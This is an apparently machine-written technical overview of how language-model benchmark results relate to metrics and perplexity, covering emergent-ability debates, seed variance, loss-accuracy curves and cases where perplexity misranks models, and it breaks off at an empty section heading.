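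People can easily mistake a flat score for a limit of a model's design. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

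Wei and colleagues already suspected that the metrics contributed to the jumps in accuracy. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because accuracy also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

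In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most claimed cases of emergent abilities, including multiple-choice ones, resulted from the metric, and they tested this in three ways.

In the arithmetic experiment, four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size. The same outputs improved gradually with size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in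 the answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored LaMDA's answers on some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the steps disappeared.

In the vision experiments, the researchers produced steps on purpose. Small image networks improved smoothly with size on ordinary measures. In one family trained to classify handwritten characters, accuracy on single images rose gradually. When the researchers gave credit only if the network classified several images in a row correctly, a sharp step appeared.

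The arithmetic experiment is the best evidence of the three, because it changed only how the same outputs were scored. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. The vision experiments show that a metric can create a step, but not that metrics created the steps seen in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some emergent abilities might be real.

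### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found steps that remained under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese corpus, tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

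On eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark similar to MMLU. The value of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer, so developers can't use it as a threshold for their own models.

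Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to the correct option in MMLU and C-Eval. It stayed at about 25% until the models reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they showed that this improvement need not reflect any knowledge.

If correct answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always gives 70% to the same position and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to give 25% to every option, its Brier score improves to 0.75 and its average loss over the options falls from 1.82 to 1.39 nats, but it is still no better at telling which answer is correct. A gradual improvement in a continuous score is evidence of ability only once the score is better than the best a model could get while ignoring the question. The same objection would apply to the LaMDA result if the small models' Brier scores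 were worse than 0.75 on four-option tasks, or than 0.5 on two-option ones.

This experiment weakens the claim that continuous metrics always remove steps, but it covers only two of the four benchmarks. On GSM8K, Du and colleagues reported only exact match on the final answer, so the flat start could hide gradual improvement in the solutions. Another possible explanation for the MMLU result is that the models had not yet learned the answer format.

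### Steps caused by the answer format

A letter score can also stay at chance because the model hasn't learned the format yet, as happened with the 7-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues followed. A continuous metric based on the letters' probabilities doesn't help, since these also stay near 25% each until the model learns the format.

Gu and colleagues note that developers almost always score MMLU by answer letter. If Du and colleagues did too, part of the threshold they report may come from the format. However, Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with similar prompts, improved smoothly, and they suggest that MMLU is just harder. Cloze scores for the same checkpoints would help show how much of the threshold comes from the format.

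Developers who train small models often avoid letter scoring for this reason. Tirosh and colleagues, for example, kept the cloze version of MMLU in their main results but left out the letter version. For stronger models, the format can change the size of the gap between two models. In published ARC-Challenge results, Llama 3 8B leads the older Llama 2 13B by 11 points with letter scoring but by less than one point with cloze scoring.

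### Steps that vary by seed

Most plots of accuracy against model size show one training run per size, so a step may be partly luck if runs of the same size differ greatly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 200 small models of each size, with different seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then measured the models' accuracy on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a series with one run per size could jump from the failing cluster to the successful one.

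For example, suppose successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 0%, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. Average accuracy rises steadily from 16% to 64%. A developer who trains one model of each size might see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. So exact match didn't create the difference between runs.

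They found a similar split on MMLU, but there the answer format was largely responsible. Pretraining a large model repeatedly would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more. Guessing among the four letters would score about 25%, so the copies near 0% were failing to answer with a valid letter. The loss on the MMLU answers also split into clusters, but the overall training loss formed a single smooth distribution, so perplexity on general text would not have revealed the split.

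Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for steps during ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "9" after "1 … 9 1 … 8". Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

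Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Several attention heads, the parts of the model that determine which earlier tokens it uses, started to pick out the relevant tokens at the same point. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the new patterns helped cause the jump.

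A raw probability can exaggerate a jump, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on an ordinary plot. But some jumps are real changes in the model. The same researchers trained a small model on an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss itself stayed level for long periods and fell abruptly each time the model learned which bits mattered for another output. The clearest examples of such changes are narrow skills in small models, whereas a broad benchmark such as MMLU combines many skills that a model may learn at different times.

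### Checks that separate the causes

A developer who sees a step can test the possible causes separately. Most of the checks need only new scores for existing models:

| Possible cause | What to do | What to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The test is too small to detect low accuracy | Add questions, or sample many answers to each one | Models that looked equal separate, and accuracy rises gradually |
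| A threshold or exact match hides progress | Rescore the same outputs with log-probability or edit distance | The score improves before the step and beats a model that ignores the question |
| The model can't use the answer format | Compare cloze and letter scores; count invalid answers; try very easy questions in the same format | Cloze scores are above chance, or the model fails the easy questions too |
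| Runs of the same size differ by luck | Train several seeds at the sizes around the step | Runs split into successes and failures, but the average changes gradually |
| The model acquires the skill suddenly | Measure log-probability at closely spaced checkpoints, with several seeds | Log-probability jumps within individual runs, possibly at different times |

More than one cause may apply, as with the Qwen models that differed by seed in whether they learned the format.

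Detecting very low accuracy can take many samples. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) compared seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They drew 4,096 answers per problem from each model to establish the models' true order. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an alternative called PassUntil, which samples answers until the model succeeds and so can measure very small chances of success.

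Giving models partial solutions is a check that takes fewer resources. Van Adrichem and colleagues put part of a worked solution in the prompt, either its opening section or the whole text with some words hidden, and varied how much they showed. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. In one family of base models, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until training compute reached 10²² floating-point operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

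Such a result shows that models with the same score of zero differ in something relevant to the task. It doesn't show that the weaker ones can almost solve the problems alone, since following a solution is easier than finding one. The ranking's accuracy also depends on the size of the hint. On AIME, it was highest when models were given the first 70% of the solution, and much lower when they were given all of it.

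For models with accuracy this close to zero, the loss on the correct solution may be a poor substitute for sampling. When van Adrichem and colleagues ranked the seven AIME models by their loss on the reference solutions, the order agreed only weakly with the true one (a Kendall's tau of 0.33). On a similar set of models and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test in many subjects, the two orders agreed no better than chance (−0.05). Sampling a single answer per problem, with a hint, ranked the models better on both tests. The models came from different families, so their losses may partly reflect how closely the reference solutions matched the style of their training data.

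## Checking that perplexity tracks accuracy as models grow

A smooth measure is useful only if the models it ranks higher also do better on tasks. To check this, researchers plot each model's task score against its loss on held-out text. If the points lie close to one curve, developers can estimate a model's score from its loss, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. If two kinds of model lie on separate curves, a model of one kind may have a lower loss than a model of the other kind but also a lower score.

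### Models trained on the same data

The relation is clearest among models that differ only in size and length of training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied checkpoints of Meta's open OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all with the same tokenizer and training corpus. The paper reports perplexity on a held-out part of that corpus, which included books, news and subtitles, and average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in each prompt.

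The curves of accuracy against perplexity for the six sizes largely overlapped, so a small model and a large one with the same perplexity had about the same accuracy. The curves separated when accuracy was plotted against training compute or training tokens instead. At equal compute, the smaller models did better, except for the very smallest, and at an equal number of tokens, the larger ones did better. Du and colleagues later found a similar overlap on another corpus, although some of their scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold.

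Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted a formula to the relation. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three open corpora: C4 (a cleaned crawl of the web), RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured loss on held-out text from C4 and the average error, which is 100% minus accuracy, on 17 tasks. For each training corpus, the average error followed:

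error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

Here ε is the error that very poor models approach, and k and γ are constants estimated from the data. If ε is 80% and γ is 0.69, each 1-nat reduction in loss doubles the gap between the model's error and 80%, so the error could be 75% at a loss of 4 nats, 70% at 3 and 60% at 2. The same reduction in loss improves accuracy more when the loss is already low.

### Public models from different developers

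Models from different developers differ in data, tokenizer and architecture as well as size. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks in three areas. It measured loss on recent texts in bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for English text, and gave every model a context length of 1,900 tokens.

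| Area | Text for measuring loss | Benchmarks | Correlation of loss with average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | Five, including HellaSwag, TriviaQA and MMLU | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH and two others | −0.953 |

The correlations are negative because lower loss goes with higher scores. They were much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmarks, as when loss on web pages was compared with scores on mathematics problems, or loss on code with scores on general knowledge. Huang and colleagues also found a weaker relation on MMLU when they used letter scoring instead of cloze scoring. Letter scoring raised the scores of the Yi and Qwen models by about 20 points on average, which may be because they were trained on multiple-choice questions.

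The mathematics result leaves out three Qwen models. Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had been trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, and their scores were higher than expected from their losses. Including them weakens the correlation from −0.953 to about −0.89. Excluding them is reasonable, but a developer comparing unfamiliar models may not know which ones to exclude.

Coding has a similar exception. CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had almost the same loss on Python code (0.268 and 0.262 bits per character), but their average coding scores were 32.7% and 46.6%. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek-Coder had trained on private data resembling the tests, but they couldn't confirm it.

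Huang and colleagues described the relation as a straight line, whereas Gadre and colleagues' formula is a curve. These results are compatible, because a short stretch of a smooth curve looks almost straight. For code models, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports a logarithmic relation. The shape matters for forecasting scores, but ranking models only requires that lower loss consistently goes with better scores.

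### Why the pretraining data matters most

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see which changes moved models onto a different curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own training runs and some from public models. For each checkpoint, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, given the questions. For any one recipe, the two losses followed this curve:

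answer loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or architecture had little effect once the researchers measured loss in bits per byte, and changing the model size or context length had almost none.

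They also compared individual models of about 420 million parameters after 8 billion training tokens. Llama is a standard transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text without attention. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, and The Pile mixes many kinds of text.

| Training corpus | Architecture | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on answers to five benchmarks |
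|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same general loss, but their answer losses differ by 0.74. Changing the architecture instead of the training corpus shifts the answer loss by at most 0.16. The best corpus also depends on the task. The C4 models have lower answer losses than the FineWeb-Edu models on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but much higher ones on ARC and MMLU.

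These results concern the loss on correct answers, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a Mamba model's answer loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. The finding that training settings don't matter comes from a test of only two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) and *Nexus* (2026) describe exceptions, in which pretraining loss doesn't predict the later task performance of models trained on the same data with different settings.

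Developers who run short of new text may repeat their corpus or have another model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether this changes the relation between perplexity and accuracy. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on parts of Dolma-3, an open corpus. Some models trained on the same documents up to 64 times, and others on a mixture of the originals and up to 16 paraphrases of each.

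The researchers measured bits per byte (BPB) on held-out Dolma-3 documents and average accuracy on five tasks, including HellaSwag and the reading test SQuAD. For harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, they used the BPB of the correct answers. In both cases the repeated and paraphrased runs fell on a single curve, as they did for each task separately. This is probably because the paraphrases kept the subject matter of the original documents, whereas C4 and FineWeb-Edu contain different selections of web pages. However, the plots cover more than a 40-fold range of model sizes, so small differences between the two methods would be hard to see.

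In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the shared curve the "perplexity–capability correspondence" and rely on it to compare model designs. If two designs train on the same data and lie on the same curve, the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding accuracy with less compute. Developers can therefore choose between designs without knowing the accuracy in advance.

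The paper illustrates the correspondence in an appendix and checks it in a case study. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which control the size of its internal values. They trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, trying at least 128 combinations of training settings for each design and size. They plotted accuracy against loss on a few tasks easy enough for small models, including ARC-Easy. Both designs followed the same trend, so they used loss to choose between them. They warn that changing the pretraining data breaks the correspondence, so this method can't be used to choose a corpus.

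### Why averages track loss better than single tasks

Gadre and colleagues used small models to predict the error of models with 6.9 billion parameters, first predicting the loss and then converting it into error. The table gives the relative error of these predictions.

| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
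| C4 | 29% | 15% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model's actual error on HellaSwag were 30%, a relative error of 80% would put the prediction off by 24 points. The averages were much easier to predict, partly because a task on which the model does better than expected can offset one on which it does worse. If each task's score typically differs from its trend by 4 points, independently of the others, the average of 17 tasks typically differs by 4 / √17, or about 1 point. As with the questions in a benchmark, averaging doesn't remove errors that many tasks share.

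Averages are also smoother because tasks improve at different losses. Xia and colleagues compared 12 BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy rose gradually with six on which it rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8. Averaging over many tasks spreads out these sharp rises. A single task may also track loss poorly because most models score high on it, or because loss was measured on a different kind of text. In Huang and colleagues' data, most models scored above 75% on HellaSwag, which left little room for differences. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its correlation with loss strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when the researchers measured loss on textbooks instead of web pages.

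The most accurate predictions in the table aren't necessarily typical. Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one small model scored 10 points or more above chance on each. When they left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the data used to fit the formula, the error of the RedPajama prediction rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Developers who care about a particular ability also need to look at the curve for the task that measures it.

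### Why a high correlation says little about similar models

A correlation depends on how different the models are as well as on how closely they follow the curve. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points for every nat of loss removed, and individual models differ from this trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then:

size of the correlation = 20σ / √((20σ)² + 1.5²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' losses, in nats. For models of very different sizes, σ might be 0.3, which gives a correlation of −0.97. For similar models with a σ of 0.03, the correlation is only −0.37. The trend and the scatter around it are the same in both groups, but in the second group the differences in loss are too small to stand out from the scatter.

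For a choice between two models, the gap between their losses matters more than the correlation. If the scatter is normally distributed and independent between models, the example gives:

| Gap in loss | Expected gap in accuracy | Chance that the model with lower loss scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 nats | 6.0 points | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 54% |

Huang and colleagues' data show the same effect. Across the 19 general-purpose models they tested on knowledge and common sense, the correlation was −0.935, and the model with the lower loss had the higher average score in 152 of 170 pairs, leaving out one pair with equal losses. These were the six largest:

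| Model | Loss on web pages (bits per character) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.527 | 63.1% |
| Jamba 52B | 0.542 | 62.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 0.557 | 61.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 0.557 | 61.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.559 | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 0.568 | 62.6% |

Among these six, the correlation is −0.31, and ranking by loss orders 7 of 14 pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Mixtral has the highest score but the second-highest loss. The six scores span 2.2 points, while the scores of all 19 models typically differ from the fitted line by 1.9 points.

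Recent comparisons of training methods have the same problem. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) examines several low-rank methods, which simplify the matrices involved in training so that it takes fewer resources. Across 90 checkpoints, predictions based on perplexity correlated with task performance at about 0.87. But Fira, the method with the lowest perplexity at every model size, did not lead on every kind of task. CoLA led on several kinds at two model sizes, though its perplexity was not among the two lowest.

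*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model, most of which trained on altered copies of their data. Every altered version had higher average accuracy than the baseline, but the version with the lowest loss had the second-highest accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to 1 or 2 points of accuracy, which is small compared with the noise in the individual benchmarks.

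Some of the scatter among similar models comes from noise in the accuracy scores, so a weak correlation between loss and accuracy doesn't prove that loss is the worse guide. Because of this noise, the researchers in that comparison treated loss as their main measure. Accuracy also varied considerably between checkpoints in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). But where the task results showed a clear best batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights), it was close to the one that minimised loss.

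### How to check the relation

A developer can check whether perplexity tracks accuracy using models and checkpoints from earlier experiments. The numbers below continue the example of 20 points per nat and a scatter of 1.5 points.

1. **Group the models by pretraining corpus.** Within each group, include several sizes, checkpoints and seeds, along with any designs or settings to be compared. Models trained on different corpora need separate curves until the data show that one curve fits them all.

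2. **Measure loss on text that resembles the tasks.** Use the same held-out text and context length for every model, and bits per byte if the tokenizers differ. In Huang and colleagues' tests on web pages, the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters. Comparing very similar models may take more text.

3. **Choose tasks that even the small models can do.** Gadre and colleagues required a score at least 10 points above chance from one of their small models. Score every model in the same format, and keep the results for each task as well as the average.

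4. **Plot accuracy against loss and mark each design separately.** Fit one curve to all the models in a group, then check whether any design lies consistently above or below it. With six independent runs of each of two designs, the difference between their average distances from the curve has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/6) = 0.9 points. A difference of more than about 2 points would suggest that they need separate curves. Checkpoints from one run don't count as independent runs.

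5. **Separate noise from differences that loss misses.** Suppose repeated runs of one recipe, which have almost the same loss, vary in accuracy by 1.2 points. The rest of the scatter, √(1.5² − 1.2²) = 0.9 points, comes mostly from differences between recipes that loss doesn't capture. More seeds would reduce the first part but not the second.

6. **Calculate the smallest gap in loss that can support a decision.** For a 95% chance that the recipe with lower loss is really the more accurate one, the gap must be at least:

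   gap = 1.64 × √2 × remaining scatter / points of accuracy per nat

With a remaining scatter of 0.9 points, this gives 1.64 × 1.41 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.10 nats, or a difference of about 10% in perplexity. Candidates closer than that need a direct comparison on the tasks, with enough questions and seeds to detect the expected difference.

7. **Test the curve on models left out of the fit.** Leave out the largest models and predict their accuracy from their loss. Then take pairs of similar models and count how often the one with lower loss is more accurate. The first test covers the change in size, and the second covers the choice between close candidates. Repeat both whenever the pretraining data changes.

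## Spotting comparisons in which perplexity misleads

Perplexity tracks accuracy best when the models have similar training data and perplexity is measured on text that resembles the tasks. Otherwise, the model with lower perplexity can be less accurate. Researchers have documented six ways this happens, each requiring a different check.

### Text that doesn't represent the tasks

A perplexity score is an average over text the developer chose. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured how much that choice matters. They divided text from 16 sources into 546 domains, such as academic fields, Reddit forums and programming languages. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the same tokenizer and settings, each on a different public corpus.

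The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another. The second collection contains a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset papers, and C4's filters had probably removed LaTeX from the training data. The tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would have produced a perplexity of only about 50,000.

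An overall average can hide even a gap like this. If the LaTeX papers made up 1% of the test text and the model had a perplexity of 14 on the rest, its overall perplexity would be 15.5. Another model with a perplexity of 16 on both the LaTeX and the rest would look worse overall, despite being far better at LaTeX. Common tokens also dominate the average. When Magnusson and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter model on web pages, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half the total loss. The model usually predicted these tokens well, but they occurred so often that their small losses added up.

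The ranking of the six models by perplexity agreed with their ranking on some tasks and conflicted with it on others. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which is negative when models with lower perplexity have higher accuracy:

| Text for measuring perplexity | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | −0.77 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.09 |
| RedPajama | 0.94 | −0.52 | −0.20 |

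Ranking the six models by perplexity on RedPajama almost reverses their HellaSwag ranking. The individual figures are unreliable, because six models are very few and their rankings on the same task had an average correlation of only 0.51 from one checkpoint to the next. Still, the figures don't support using perplexity on one text as a substitute for every task.

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict when they compared seven ways of choosing how much of each kind of text to train on. They trained models with 160 million parameters on SlimPajama, a corpus with seven parts, including books, code and scientific papers. Across the seven methods, perplexity had a correlation of 0.53 with the average score on eight tasks, so lower perplexity tended to go with worse scores. The method with the best average score left out books, GitHub code and C4. Chen and colleagues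 suggest that these parts may not be needed for the tasks, although they count towards the average perplexity.

BoolQ produced most of the differences in the average score. Its scores ranged from 39% to 61%, while the average of the other seven tasks ranged from 29.1% to 29.8%. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" scores about 62% and always answering "no" scores about 38%. The models may have differed mainly in which answer they favoured, so the correlation of 0.53 is weak evidence that lower perplexity harmed them.

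Developers can detect unrepresentative text by reporting perplexity separately for each domain. If the model with the lowest perplexity changes from one domain to another, the overall ranking depends on the mixture of text, and developers should give most weight to the domains closest to the intended use. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain and removed training documents that overlapped with the test text. They warn that domains with short documents tend to have higher perplexity because the model has less context, so high perplexity in these domains doesn't necessarily mean the model is unfamiliar with the subject.

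### Models from different families

Even on text about the right subject, perplexity depends on style and formatting as well as facts. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) used a method called FACTOR to isolate the facts. They took 2,994 passages from Wikipedia and used a language model to write three false versions of one sentence in each. A false version might change the year a judge took office. A model gets a point if it assigns the true sentence a higher average log-probability per token than any of the false ones.

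Perplexity and FACTOR accuracy correlated highly overall, but they disagreed about some pairs of models from different families:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6% |

GPT-J-6B has slightly lower perplexity than OPT-66B, but its accuracy is 4.2 points lower, more than three times the standard error of the gap. Their losses differ by only 0.03 nats, so perplexity alone gave little reason to prefer either model. The second pair is a stronger warning because GPT-Neo-2.7B's loss is 0.12 nats lower than the other model's, which would be a substantial gap between models from the same family, yet its accuracy is no higher.

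Muhlgay and colleagues then checked whether the FACTOR result held for text that the models wrote themselves. They had GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B continue passages from the point where the true and false sentences diverge, and people judged the continuations. Among the continuations that addressed the fact in question, 38.8% of OPT-66B's were true, compared with 24.8% of GPT-J-6B's. OPT-66B, which had slightly higher perplexity, was therefore also more accurate when writing freely.

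A developer can check whether perplexity misleads in comparisons between model families by plotting task accuracy against loss. If the families fall on separate curves, perplexity can still rank models within each family, but choosing between families requires testing their accuracy directly. When no benchmark covers the subject, a developer can use FACTOR to build test questions from any collection of factual text.

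### Equal loss from different internal solutions

Two models can assign nearly the same probabilities to every token but compute them in different ways. The difference matters if developers later train the models on other tasks, because the new training builds on those internal computations.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed this with masked language models, which fill in a missing word instead of predicting the next one. The researchers generated artificial text from known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models to near that minimum, then trained either the models themselves or a simple classifier on top of them to do another task, such as identifying part of a sentence's grammatical structure.

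In one set of experiments, models with almost the same pretraining loss differed in accuracy on downstream tasks. Accuracy kept rising when pretraining continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models did worse if their training included an extra objective designed to make them less useful for other tasks. Another comparison used a simulated lookup table that gives exactly the right probability for every word and so has the lowest possible loss. A simple classifier was less accurate when trained on the table's outputs than when trained on the internal representations of a trained model.

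Among models with equal loss, those that did better on downstream tasks had flatter solutions, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less. Liu and colleagues proved that the randomness in ordinary training favours flat solutions once the loss is near its minimum. They also proved that flatness helps with downstream tasks in a simplified artificial language, but in other settings they showed only a correlation.

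Models trained on real text are much further from the lowest possible loss than those in the artificial experiments. Xia and colleagues found that OPT models of different sizes had about the same accuracy at the same perplexity when tested without further training. The artificial experiments are therefore most relevant to developers who plan to fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. If the candidate models' losses are almost equal, a short fine-tuning run on a few relevant tasks can reveal differences that the loss doesn't.

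### Later training that changes the order

Fine-tuning can also reverse a clear difference between base models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on ARC. The final checkpoint was no better than one with half as much pretraining.

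To find out why, the researchers trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, then added random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. With invented figures, the process looks like this:

| Pretraining tokens | Loss before fine-tuning | Increase from fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
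|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.60 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| 2 trillion | 2.50 | 0.08 | 2.58 |
| 3 trillion | 2.45 | 0.16 | 2.61 |

The third checkpoint is the best before fine-tuning, but the second is the best afterwards. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, though it also limits how much the model learns from the new data.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints were saved from a single run at different learning rates, which could have affected the comparison. The small models avoid this problem because each finished its own learning-rate schedule. But Springer and colleagues found no such decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so the result doesn't mean developers should generally stop pretraining early.

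Fine-tuning can also change the ranking of models trained for the same length of time. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different data mixtures, filtering and training objectives. They then fine-tuned each variant on three kinds of task. For all 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether measurements taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which one did better afterwards, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

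| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common-sense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy on questions with retrieved documents, after a few examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, so variants with lower perplexity tended to perform worse. A likely reason is that the variants had different training objectives. Some were trained to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, while others were trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which earlier research had found useful before fine-tuning. The 33% to 38% range may therefore not apply to models that differ only in their training data.

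Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five measurements. It was correct about 73% to 75% of the time, but less reliable for variants that performed similarly after fine-tuning. A developer can use such measurements to drop the weakest candidates, but should fine-tune the rest on the planned data and tune the learning rate for each one. Perplexity can also mislead in comparisons of finished reasoning models. Ivanov found that newer ones performed better than older ones even when their base models had the same perplexity.

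### Confidence that outweighs correctness

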